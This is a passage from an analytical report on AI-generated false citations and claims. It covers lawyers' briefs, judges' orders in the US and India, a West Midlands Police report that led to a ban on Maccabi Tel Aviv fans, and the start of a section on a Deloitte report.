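### Who answers for a shared filing

A lawyer who is not licensed in a court can usually appear there for a single case, often alongside a local lawyer who belongs to that court's bar. The local lawyer may sign a brief that colleagues elsewhere wrote. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, for example, one local lawyer swore to remain responsible for a New York colleague's filings and to keep signing them with Rule 11 in mind.

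A November 2026 ruling from Delaware shows that a court can enforce that duty without a fine. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach of professional conduct rules over a brief from the previous year, in which the court itself had discovered false authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of the lawyers but not on local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility.

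The leniency is understandable, since he had little time to check and did not try to shift the blame. But if a late draft reduces the penalty for signing it unread, local counsel has less reason to insist on an earlier one. Judge Rankin, who sanctioned lawyers in Wyoming for allowing their signatures on a motion they had not seen, set a stricter standard. Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* reports Rankin's advice that a lawyer who has not made a reasonable inquiry should not sign. Lawyers may also be able to get more time. In a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas noted that the several lawyers on a flawed filing had not asked for an extension and apparently had not discussed one.

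In the Pennsylvania case, the judge fined one lawyer $4,000 and required her and local counsel to circulate the ruling, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). Local counsel have fared worse elsewhere. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) sanctioned a local lawyer for filing a colleague's response without checking it, though he had no part in drafting it. In 2026 a Mississippi judge sanctioned and disqualified every lawyer on both sides of a case, including local counsel, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *A Pox on Everyone's House* (2026).

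Courts also disagree about whether to sanction firms. Wilner made the firms pay and spared the individual lawyers, because the process had failed on both sides of the collaboration. Manasco sanctioned individual lawyers but released their firm, Butler Snow, because it had warned its lawyers about AI since June 2023 and responded seriously to the errors. Her reasoning gives firms a reason to write policies, but Butler Snow's policies had failed to stop Reeves. The firm had no specific policy on whose names should appear on a filing, and it told Manasco that it needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify a filing even when it comes from a senior colleague.

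A firm's ban on AI doesn't necessarily protect the lawyer who signs a filing. Wilbur describes an Alberta appeal in which a lawyer had banned AI tools at his firm, but a contractor supplied a brief containing invented citations. The court held the lawyer ultimately responsible.

### Do sanctions make signatories check?

The case for personal sanctions is strongest for people like Cranford and Vahedy, who had no particular reason to suspect AI. A warning about AI tools does little to help lawyers who don't know they are handling AI text. But if they expect to answer personally for any false citation, they have a reason to look up every citation, including those from a trusted partner. Checking Reeves's additions would have taken Cranford very little time.

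Small fines are a weak incentive to check citations. Suppose a signatory believes that one filing in 500 contains an invented citation and that the court will always find it. A $3,000 fine then costs an average of $6 per filing, much less than the cost of the time needed to check a brief. Damage to a lawyer's reputation could matter more, but Manasco doubted that it was enough. She argued that if fines and embarrassment worked, courts would not have so many cases to cite, which is partly why she chose disqualification. Even the client's reaction was mild, as Alabama's attorney general still wanted Lunsford as counsel after learning of the false citations.

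Judge Janet Hall made a similar argument at a hearing in Connecticut in September 2025, warning that an "eye-catching sanction" might be necessary, according to Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'* (2025). EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?*, a commentary on *Johnson*, instead favours calibrated penalties under a consistent framework and argues that these can deter lawyers without being excessive.

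The record since then does not look encouraging. Sullivan & Cromwell filed its motion more than eight months after *Johnson*. The Daily Record (2026) reported in May that lawyers were increasingly filing documents with AI errors they had missed. Some lawyers seem very hard to deter. Federal judge Katherine Failla found that one kept filing unchecked AI citations despite court orders and the threat of sanctions, according to the National Law Review.

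But a rising number of cases does not show that sanctions have failed, because lawyers' use of AI may have grown just as quickly. If the pace of the first nine months of 2026 continues, Charlotin's database will gain about 2.2 times as many entries for US lawyers in 2026 as in 2025. Wilbur cites a survey from the previous year in which 63% of lawyers said they used AI at work, but only 12% did so regularly. If the number of AI-assisted filings rises in proportion to regular use, an increase from 12% to about 27% would produce the same growth in cases even if lawyers checked as carefully as before. If use grew faster than that, the error rate per AI-assisted filing would have fallen.

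Opponents and judges have also become more alert, which would raise the number of known cases even if lawyers made no more mistakes than before. Lawyers whom sanctions deter never appear in the count, because they fix their citations before filing. The recent fall in the database's quarterly totals is equally weak evidence that sanctions work, since Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools.

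Butler Snow's response is some direct evidence that the threat of a penalty can change procedures. After Manasco ordered the firm to explain the false citations, it promised to confirm before filing that every citation was real, accurate and relevant. That would cover both an existence check and a source check. But the firm was hoping for leniency when it made the promise, and the promise does not show how well the new procedure worked.

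Fear of sanctions may also lead lawyers to fix only the most obvious problems. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case, a lawyer removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in place, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026). The opposing side's reply, filed five days after the brief, identified invented citations, quotations and legal propositions (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Leiske v. Kidd*). The court fined the lawyer $2,500 and did not penalise the firm (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, 2026).

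## How did invented cases get into judges' own orders?

In *Lacey*, Michael Wilner found the false citations because he tried to read the cases. Other judges have signed orders that cite invented cases. In the clearest examples, a judge signed a draft written by one side's lawyer, a draft left the judge's office before the usual checks, or a judge used an AI tool to look for precedents.

### Drafts by one side's lawyer

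A proposed order is a ruling that a lawyer writes for a judge to sign. The lawyer sets out the facts, the law and the result in the client's favour, and the judge can sign the draft, edit it or reject it. Judges in many US state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft orders, according to *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. This saves busy courts a lot of writing, but it means the judge signs a ruling drafted by someone with an interest in the outcome.

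Hannah Payne is serving life plus 13 years in Georgia for murder and other crimes. When she asked for a new trial, assistant district attorney Deborah Leslie used AI software to draft the state's briefs against her and did not verify the cases it supplied. Leslie also used the software for the proposed order, which included some of the same cases. The trial judge adopted much of her draft, according to Reuters' *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026), and refused a new trial on 12 September 2025.

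Payne appealed to the Supreme Court of Georgia. In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the justices wrote that they spent "significant time and resources" discovering the misconduct. The opinion does not mention a warning from Payne's lawyers. At oral argument on 18 March 2026, the justices asked Leslie whether the false citations had been in the proposed order she gave the judge. She said she did not believe so, and that the order had changed after she prepared it. The justices pointed out that her briefs cited the same cases. Two days later they ordered her to explain nine citations, and on 27 March she admitted using AI for both the briefs and the proposed order.

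Besides those nine, Leslie identified another twelve in her trial-court briefs, and the justices found at least one that she had missed. The briefs contained at least 22 citations that were invented or did not support her point, and at least 11 of these also appear in the judge's order. A draft order may have used fewer cases than the briefs, so the lower number is not evidence that the judge was checking. Leslie's disclosure was unreliable even though the state's highest court had demanded it. She listed *Bryant v. State* as a case that did not support her argument, but it appears not to exist.

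On 5 May 2026 the court cancelled the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. It suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, required her to complete 12 extra hours of legal education, and admonished her and the district attorney's office. Two justices dissented from the admonishment of the office. They accepted that the district attorney's name was on the briefs, but argued that she had to be able to trust her staff. The majority replied that Leslie had filed the briefs on the office's behalf.

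The justices gave the judge who signed the order only advice. They "strongly encourage" trial courts to review proposed orders carefully, because a lawyer may have used AI to write them. They left any further discipline to other bodies, including the state's judicial conduct commission. Cranford, who signed a supervisor's unchecked additions in *Johnson v. Dunn*, was treated much more harshly.

This had already happened in Georgia. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case, Nimat Shahid asked a trial court to reopen the final judgment because her husband had notified her of the case only by publication. The court refused in an order that cited two nonexistent cases. The order stated that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had prepared it, and she had cited the same two cases in her response to Shahid's request. Shahid told the Georgia Court of Appeals that the cases did not exist. Lynch did not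 address the complaint in her reply, and 11 of the reply's 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. She used one of those 11, a supposed 2009 decision called *Johnson v. Johnson*, to ask for legal fees that Georgia law does not allow.

On 30 June 2025 the appeal court cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could. It made no finding about who had put the invented cases into the order. The Volokh Conspiracy had not previously seen a court point out that a judge had cited invented cases. Less than eleven weeks after the ruling, the trial judge in *Payne*, in the same state, signed Leslie's draft.

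Neither judge's account of the signing is on record, but an invented case can be harder to spot in a proposed order than in a brief. The judge has usually already read a brief by the lawyer who drafted the order, so an invented case cited in both may look familiar the second time.

### Drafts that went out before the usual checks

Two federal judges said instead that the public had seen a draft before anyone had finished checking it. On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion that let shareholders continue a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in the opinion, but did not ask him to change his decision.

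Most of the cases in their letter were real. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* lists three whose outcomes Neals had misstated. He cited them in support of letting the suit go ahead, but the judge in each one had thrown out the claims. The opinion also contained quotations that did not appear in the cases cited, and two statements wrongly attributed to CorMedix and its chief executive. Checking only that the cases existed would not have caught the error in *Dang v. Amarin*, for example, because the case is real and Neals gave the right court and year. Someone had to read the decision to learn that the company had won.

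Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the letter. On 19 August he issued a replacement that reached the same result. Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, then asked him for an explanation. In a reply sent through the federal courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research. The intern had no permission, told nobody and broke the rules of both the law school and Neals's office. Neals had given his staff the rule against generative AI only verbally.

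The other judge, Henry Wingate in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July 2025. It blocked, until a fuller hearing, a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. The order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case. According to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, they included the Mississippi Library Association and other organisations that might plausibly have sued. The order also quoted phrases that are not in the law and cited declarations from four people who may not exist.

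The state's lawyers reported these errors within two days. Software that checks case citations would have done little to catch invented plaintiffs, but anyone with the list of parties could have spotted them. On 23 July Wingate replaced the order with a corrected one that still carried the original date. He took the first version off the public record, and on 1 August he refused to restore it. He attributed the problems to clerical errors and wrote that "No further explanation is warranted", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

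Wingate did explain in October, after Grassley wrote to him as well. He wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to compile public information from the case file, and that someone had then posted an early, unreviewed draft (Wingate, 2025). He said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm facts, not a mistake in the core legal reasoning.

That may explain the first order but not the corrected one, which still cited a nonexistent 1974 appeal decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. By then Wingate's office knew the draft was unreliable. Perhaps someone fixed only the errors the state had complained about, much as the lawyers in *Lacey* first corrected only the two citations Wilner had asked about. Wingate did not mention *Cousins* in his letter, although the news outlet Mississippi Today had questioned the case in July, according to Robinson (2026),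 in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*.

The two judges' letters describe a normal process with several levels of review and software that checks citations, but neither explains who posted the draft or whether the judge had read it. The letters are dated a day apart and share the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed", so they are probably not independent accounts. Even if both are accurate, they show at most that the drafts skipped the usual review, not that it would have caught the errors. Both judges have since tightened their procedures.

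On 22 October 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit cancelled a later, longer-lasting injunction by Wingate against the same law and gave the case to another judge. The panel's majority called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". The false material was one reason for the decision, and the majority also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. Like the Georgia justices, the panel did not sanction the judge, though reassigning the case was a serious rebuke.

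### Judges who did the research themselves

In the two best-documented Indian cases, the invented precedents apparently did not come from a lawyer. In one, a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, in the state of Andhra Pradesh, was hearing a property dispute. The defendants asked her to reject a report on the land by an advocate commissioner, a lawyer whom the court appoints to inspect a site. On 19 August 2025 she refused, citing four precedents that did not exist. One of the references, as the higher courts quote it, gives the year as 1071.

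The defendants challenged her order in the state's High Court and said the cases were not real. On 26 September the court asked the judge for a report. She replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed its references were genuine. After the High Court's request she had searched for them in the law journals and official databases, a check she could have made before signing, and found nothing.

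The High Court therefore knew about the invented cases when it ruled on 21 January 2026. It accepted the judge's explanation and upheld her order, because genuine decisions supported the same legal principle. A legal database lists the ruling as Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2026), a garbled title that seems to come from an English case quoted in the ruling.

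The defendants went to India's Supreme Court, which took up the matter on 27 February. In *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), two justices declared that basing a decision on fake judgments would be misconduct, not just an error. They temporarily barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report and sought the views of the government's law officers and the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers. At a hearing in May, the justices asked the Bar Council to form an expert committee, according to *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026). The trial judge's own report contradicts that article's description of the false judgments as "cited by a litigant".

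A second case reached the same two justices in July. Jammu and Kashmir Bank wanted to start insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's loans. The National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai agreed on 28 August 2024, citing six judgments. The Supreme Court checked them in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026) and found that three of the citations matched no judgment. Two cited real cases correctly, but the paragraphs the tribunal quoted from them did not exist. The sixth led to a real judgment between different parties, and the quoted paragraph was again invented. Checking only that each citation existed would have caught three of the six, or four if the reader had also compared the parties' names.

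This time the intermediate appeal court did not notice the problem. One of Essel's directors appealed to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal, which dismissed the appeal on 11 September 2025. It listed all six references in one paragraph of its ruling while summarising the first tribunal's reasoning. Neither side's lawyers had detected the problem by then, according to Aggarwal, Desikan and Patel in *Non-existent citations, real consequences*.

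The appeal may have gone that way because the parties barely disputed the precedents. The director argued that a corporate restructuring had moved Essel's liabilities to another company, and that a later loan letter had dropped the guarantee. The appellate tribunal answered the restructuring argument by citing a clause in the guarantee that said a merger would not end it. A reader could follow that argument without opening any of the six cases. The director's lawyers raised the issue of the invented judgments only in the Supreme Court, which set aside both tribunals' orders on 2 July 2026 and sent the bank's application back to the first tribunal.

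The bank swore that its lawyers had not cited the six cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The bank had an obvious interest in saying so. The Supreme Court recorded the statement, but its judgment contains no explanation from the tribunal. The source of the tribunal's citations is therefore less certain than the source of those in the Vijayawada order, whose author admitted what she had done.

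### Why a false citation does more harm in an order

Parties have to obey a judge's order until a court changes it, even if its reasoning is bad, whereas a judge can simply refuse what a brief requests. Grassley (2025) argued in his letter to Neals that judges should meet a higher standard than the lawyers before them because their rulings bind people. How long an error in an order lasts therefore matters, and it varied widely in these cases.

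| Order | What it did | Time until someone raised false material in court |
|---|---|---|
| Wingate's restraining order, July 2025 | Blocked a state law | 2 days |
| CorMedix opinion, June 2025 | Let a shareholder lawsuit continue | About 3 weeks |
| Vijayawada order, August 2025 | Kept a disputed report in evidence | Less than 6 weeks |
| *Payne* order, September 2025 | Denied a new trial in a murder case | About 6 months |
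| Mumbai tribunal order, August 2024 | Opened insolvency proceedings | More than a year |

Wingate's errors were probably the easiest to see, because the state's lawyers knew who had sued them and what their own law said. An invented precedent is harder to spot because a lawyer has to look it up. The losing side has a strong motive to do that, but in the Essel case this was evidently not enough. Lawyers may also be less suspicious of a tribunal's citations than of an opponent's. In its July judgment, the Supreme Court of India observed that courts implicitly trust the precedents lawyers cite to them, and asked readers to imagine the hardship of verifying each one. If lawyers trust the court's research in the same way, false citations can pass unchecked from courts to lawyers as well as from lawyers to courts.

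Fixing an order is also slow. A lawyer who finds an invented case in an opponent's brief can usually tell the judge before the ruling, but once an invented case is in an order, the losing side often has to appeal. Payne's lawyer complained to Reuters that the prosecutor's misconduct was delaying a decision on her "strong issues for appeal". Aggarwal and colleagues note that Jammu and Kashmir Bank filed its application in 2023. After going through three levels of courts, the application was back at the tribunal where it started, and the Supreme Court asked the tribunal to decide within two weeks if possible.

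Lawyers can also cite an order in other cases to show how a court handled a similar problem, although one US trial judge's ruling does not normally bind another. Neals and Wingate both said they took their flawed versions off the public record partly because others might cite them. They were especially worried about people without lawyers, who might not realise the version they found was a mistake.

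Removing a bad order from the court's record can make it harder for appeal judges to compare it with its replacement. The Fifth Circuit's majority called itself "lucky" to have a copy of Wingate's first order, which the state of Mississippi had attached to a later motion. Removal also doesn't affect copies that lawyers have already saved. Leaving the order in place with a prominent warning would serve future readers better, provided that copies in legal databases carried the warning too.

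A search for an invented case normally turns up nothing, which is how a checker can detect it. Once a judge has cited the case, the same search may turn up a genuine court order that treats it as real. A hurried reader could take that as proof that the case exists, so a proper check has to find the case's own judgment, not just a mention of it.

### Has an invented case spread from one order to another?

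The closest documented example involves the CorMedix opinion. Before Neals withdrew it, lawyers for shareholders suing another drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, cited it in their own case in a notice of supplemental authority, which draws a judge's attention to a relevant decision. ABA Journal reports that the law firm Cooley pointed out some of the errors, and the shareholders' lawyers said they would withdraw the notice.

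This happened within about three weeks of the ruling and may be how the errors came to light. In their 22 July letter to Neals, CorMedix's lawyers mentioned that the same and related issues had already come up in the Outlook case, according to the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025). Neals later assured the administrative office that his quick withdrawal had avoided "any irreparable harm to litigants or counsel". That is probably true, but lawyers in a second lawsuit had already spent time on the opinion.

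Someone checking the sources of the Outlook notice could easily have missed the problem, because the CorMedix opinion it cited was a real ruling. They would also have had to open the cases cited in that opinion to discover that three of them had been decided the other way. Few people check a source's own sources, especially when the source is a federal court opinion.

The Outlook lawyers, though, passed along a flawed opinion, not an invented case. The clearest example of invented cases being passed along is the Indian appellate tribunal's ruling, which repeated three nonexistent judgments from the order under appeal. But the tribunal was ruling in the same dispute and describing someone else's reasoning. There seems to be no recorded example of a court relying on an invented judgment that it took from another court's order in an unrelated case.

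The lack of examples is only weak evidence that it has not happened. A judge who copied a citation from an earlier order would have little reason to record its source. The administrative office also keeps no statistics on opinions that federal judges have withdrawn (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), so there is no official list of flawed orders to search. A legal database search could still find signs of copying. Topaz and colleagues found that models working from memory usually invent a different reference each time, so the same fake case in two unrelated orders would suggest that one court copied it from the other or that both took it from the same brief. *Cousins* would be a good name to search first because it has a distinctive citation and stayed in a federal court's corrected order after a newspaper had questioned it.

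## How did an invented football match get from a police search to Parliament?

A police risk assessment often has no reader who, like the opposing side in a court case, would gain by finding a false claim in it. In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave Birmingham's safety advisers a written report that mentioned a football match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United, which never took place. Someone in the force had got the claim from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and the chief constable later gave MPs two wrong explanations of where it came from.

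Two official accounts cover most of the story. The first is *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the preliminary findings that Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, sent to the Home Secretary on 14 January 2026. It draws on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. The second is *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026), published on 22 February by the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office. It adds what the police told Parliament and some evidence that the MPs read in confidence.

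### Who advised and who decided

Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council, which issues the ground's safety certificate, convened a safety advisory group for the match, where the council, the police and other bodies discuss the risks of an event. According to the Home Secretary's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026), the council banned the away fans on the advice of the group, which had acted on a police recommendation.

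According to Beyond the Vote (2026), the government later stressed that such groups do not take binding decisions. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, wrote that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". Both statements are formally correct, but the MPs found that the police were the main driver of the decision.

The force also divided its own work. In British policing, a gold commander sets the strategy for an operation, a silver commander turns it into a plan, and each bronze commander runs one part, such as intelligence.

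### More detail and less accuracy

The police first planned to admit the away fans. They changed their minds after a video call with Dutch commanders on 1 October and after reading official Dutch reports. There had been significant disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the call. The West Midlands officer who took part took handwritten notes, turned them into an email and disposed of the notes, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

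On 7 October the silver commander briefed the advisory group orally. Cooke judged that briefing not materially inaccurate, although another officer gave a doubtful figure for how many Palestinian flags had been burned. The next day the gold commander asked the group to review whether away supporters should attend. On 9 October the group's chair replied that the proposal had met with "challenge" and asked for a "slightly more clear rationale".

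The gold commander answered on 10 October with a letter that contained several errors. It described the Amsterdam disorder as organised and aimed at Muslim communities, and mentioned people "thrown into the river". It accused Maccabi fans of setting fire to Palestinian flags, but Cooke found only one report of one person trying to burn a flag. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search.

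Other officers briefed the group on 16 October and did not repeat the letter's errors. The group advised cutting the away ticket allocation to zero, and its chair wrote to Aston Villa the same day. The Prime Minister publicly called this "the wrong decision", and Foster asked for a special meeting. On 20 October Maccabi Tel Aviv announced it would take no tickets, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police*.

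The group met again on 24 October anyway. Its chair had asked the police to set out their intelligence in writing, and had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The silver commander's report contained much more material than the oral briefings. One sentence gave Maccabi's most recent match in the UK as a Europa Conference League group game against West Ham on 9 November 2023. Like an invented journal reference, it had every detail a reader would expect. Cooke listed seven other errors, all about Amsterdam:

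| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
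| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently at the hands of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

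The reported number of Dutch officers grew as it passed through the force. Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200. West Midlands records of what the Dutch said gave a figure of about 2,000, as did the letter of 10 October. The report two weeks later gave 5,000. The Dutch recalled mentioning 5,000 officers, but for an Israeli match in Paris. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the figure a "professional assumption".

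The chair twice asked the police for a fuller justification, and each time received a document with more errors than the briefing before it. The MPs concluded that these requests had allowed the police to "further harden their evidence". Asking for more evidence works as a check only if someone then compares the answer with its sources.

### Who could have caught the errors

Anyone could have discovered that the West Ham match never took place by looking for it in a list of past fixtures. The claims about Amsterdam had to be checked against sources. The police had already assessed the official Dutch reports, which contradicted the claim about the river.

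The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating this kind of material. Cooke found that some of the information in the report never went through it, and that the bronze commander for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The most senior level of the force still seems to have approved the report. A senior officer who assumed that the intelligence staff had validated the contents would have been wrong, much as Copeland was wrong to assume in *Lacey* that someone had already checked the citations.

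The two official accounts disagree somewhat about how much to blame the advisory group. The Home Affairs Committee criticised it for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. Cooke put more of the blame on the police, who sent an unusually large and senior delegation and argued so forcefully that members had little choice but to agree. He thought the force itself should have challenged the recommendation more.

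Internal challenge seems the better remedy for secret intelligence, because outsiders can't easily test it. But the MPs have a point about Amsterdam, where the events were on the public record. A group member could have compared the police account with the published Dutch findings without seeing any intelligence.

Two outside reviewers also missed the errors. The force had asked the UK Football Policing Unit, a national body, to review its intelligence and decision-making. That review is dated 21 October, before the report with the West Ham match went to the group. Foster read documents about the Amsterdam disorder and raised no concerns about them when he wrote to the MPs on 20 November. At a hearing on 1 December, he told them he was "satisfied" with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, though he was still making inquiries. He also quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate report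 that contradicted the police account.

*The Sunday Times* eventually made the comparison. Someone had leaked the police report, and the newspaper asked the Dutch police about details the report attributed to them. Its article, published about a month after the 24 October meeting, said the Dutch did not recognise some of those details. Cooke thought this unsurprising, since the report combined material from many sources and only some came from the Dutch call. The report evidently did not make clear to an outside reader where each claim came from.

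### Did AI cause the ban?

The West Ham match cannot have caused the decision of 16 October, because it first appeared in a report written for the meeting on 24 October. By then Maccabi had declined its tickets. At most, the match helped to justify keeping the ban. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) wrote in August 2026 that the 24 October briefing "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". That is hard to reconcile with the dates unless it refers to the decision to keep the ban.

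The AI material in the 10 October letter could have had more influence, because the chair received the letter six days before the decision. The MPs saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam began with a Copilot query. They did not say which claims, or when someone ran the query. The officers who briefed the group on 16 October did not repeat the errors, but Cooke reasoned that the commanders would still have had those errors in mind when making their recommendation.

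However, the police were already leaning towards a ban before they sent the letter. On 8 October, the UK Football Policing Unit told the Home Office that the working assumption was that there would be no away fans. The chair's request the next day was about the police's preference for this. So unless someone had run the Copilot query by then, AI can only have reinforced a view the police already held.

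The police also had real grounds for concern. They had high-confidence intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. They expected large protests and wanted to avoid a repeat of the 2023 disorder involving Legia Warsaw fans. The MPs accepted that the match was high-risk, but said the police had exaggerated the danger from Maccabi's fans and played down the danger to them.

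Cooke attributed much of this to confirmation bias in the force's assessment of Maccabi's fans, meaning the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. He found no evidence that antisemitism, political interference or malice had influenced individual officers.

The list of errors supports him. All seven claims about Amsterdam make the disorder or the fans look worse than the evidence did, whereas random slips would sometimes have made them look better. The list is a selection, though, so it can't show how one-sided the whole report was. The invented match is harder to explain this way because the sentence about it doesn't accuse the fans of anything, but a lack of checking would explain it.

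The MPs agreed about confirmation bias but went a little further, concluding that the police had selected evidence partially "in order to justify the ban". Confirmation bias can be unconscious, whereas picking evidence to defend a decision that the Prime Minister has just attacked may be deliberate. Neither Cooke's letter nor the MPs' report establishes how much unconscious bias and deliberate selection each contributed to the 24 October document.

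A false claim with no known link to AI also reached Parliament. The police told the advisory group on 7 October that Jewish community groups had raised concerns about the match, and the written report contained a similar claim. In fact, the force had spoken to the Community Security Trust, a national Jewish charity, whose representative had warned that he did not speak for local people. The force's community impact assessment mentioned synagogue leaders' worries but did not record that nobody had asked the leaders directly. On 1 December, Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara told MPs that local Jewish representatives had been consulted and supported the ban. Neither claim was true. He later apologised, and the MPs found no evidence that he had meant to mislead them.

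### How the explanation went wrong

At the same hearing, MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He said it came from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. When he returned on 6 January, he said he had "a note" on the use of AI and that the force had "got to the bottom of" the matter. This time he blamed a Google search and said the force did not use AI. He had also told the inspectors that nobody had used AI tools to prepare the report.

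Another interviewee from the force told the inspectors that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford confirmed this to the MPs in a letter on 12 January and apologised. He wrote that his earlier answers reflected an "honestly held" belief based on advice he had received. The letter came six weeks after his first wrong explanation and more than eleven weeks after the report.

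The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it. The evidence it saw suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that Guildford and O'Hara did not know about it at first. Others in the force knew by 6 January, but nobody told Guildford before he gave evidence. The MPs still blamed him for a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because they had asked him specifically about AI five weeks earlier.

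The explanation therefore failed in much the same way as the original report. Guildford passed on what his staff had told him without finding out how they knew it. This resembles uncertainty absorption, the loss of evidence and doubt as a conclusion moves up a hierarchy. His January answer was more definite than his December one, but no more accurate.

Hidden AI use makes it harder to trace other errors. If the match came from Copilot, everything else the force took from Copilot needs checking too, including claims in a letter sent two weeks before the report. An investigator who thought the match came from social media would look for the post and might not check the rest of the report. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Butler Snow knew that a partner had used ChatGPT, so it was able to have hundreds of related filings checked for the same problem. West Midlands Police could not do the same while its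 leaders believed nobody had used AI.

Rules against AI can make this worse, because someone who explains where an error came from also admits to breaking the rule. The intern behind the CorMedix opinion had broken a similar rule and told nobody. West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The ban may reduce AI errors, but the Copilot search was apparently already unauthorised. In October 2026, police forces across England and Wales were also told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements, according to Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI in court cases* (2026).

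### The investigation and the final inspection report

The conduct investigation had produced no findings by late August 2026. The IOPC announced on 26 August that it was investigating Guildford, who had retired, along with three officers and a member of staff. It saw an indication that three of the five might have committed gross misconduct:

- Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report.
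- A senior officer who played a lead role in compiling the report allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate.
- The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings.

The other two are senior officers under investigation for possible misconduct, one of them over supervision of the report. These are allegations, and the notices may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. The notices cover several levels of the review chain, from the person who searched to the chief constable, whereas the penalties in *Payne* did not extend to the judge who signed the order.

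The inspectorate published its final report on 4 September. According to Police Professional, the inspectorate tells chief constables to apply robust quality checks to any intelligence or risk assessment prepared with AI, and asks the College of Policing to cover AI in its guidance on intelligence. It also calls for new guidance for safety advisory groups by the end of 2026, which would require members to declare any use of AI and always have a person verify AI material. *Safety Advisory Groups (SAGs) update* (Crabb, 2026) had listed a rewritten national framework for publication in September, with a process for escalating difficult cases.

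A duty to declare AI use would make errors easier to trace if people complied, but an employee who had used Copilot without permission would have a strong reason not to declare it. Extra checks that apply only to AI-assisted documents have the same weakness. The chief constable believed nobody had used AI to prepare the October report, so the force might never have applied such checks to it.

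## What do auditors and clients find when they check AI-assisted reports and records?

A client can also receive a document without knowing that AI helped write it. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to give independent advice on whether the system that automates penalties for people on welfare worked as intended. Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report on 4 July 2025. The report cited books and articles that do not exist and attributed words to a federal judge who never wrote them.

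### Citations completed at the last minute

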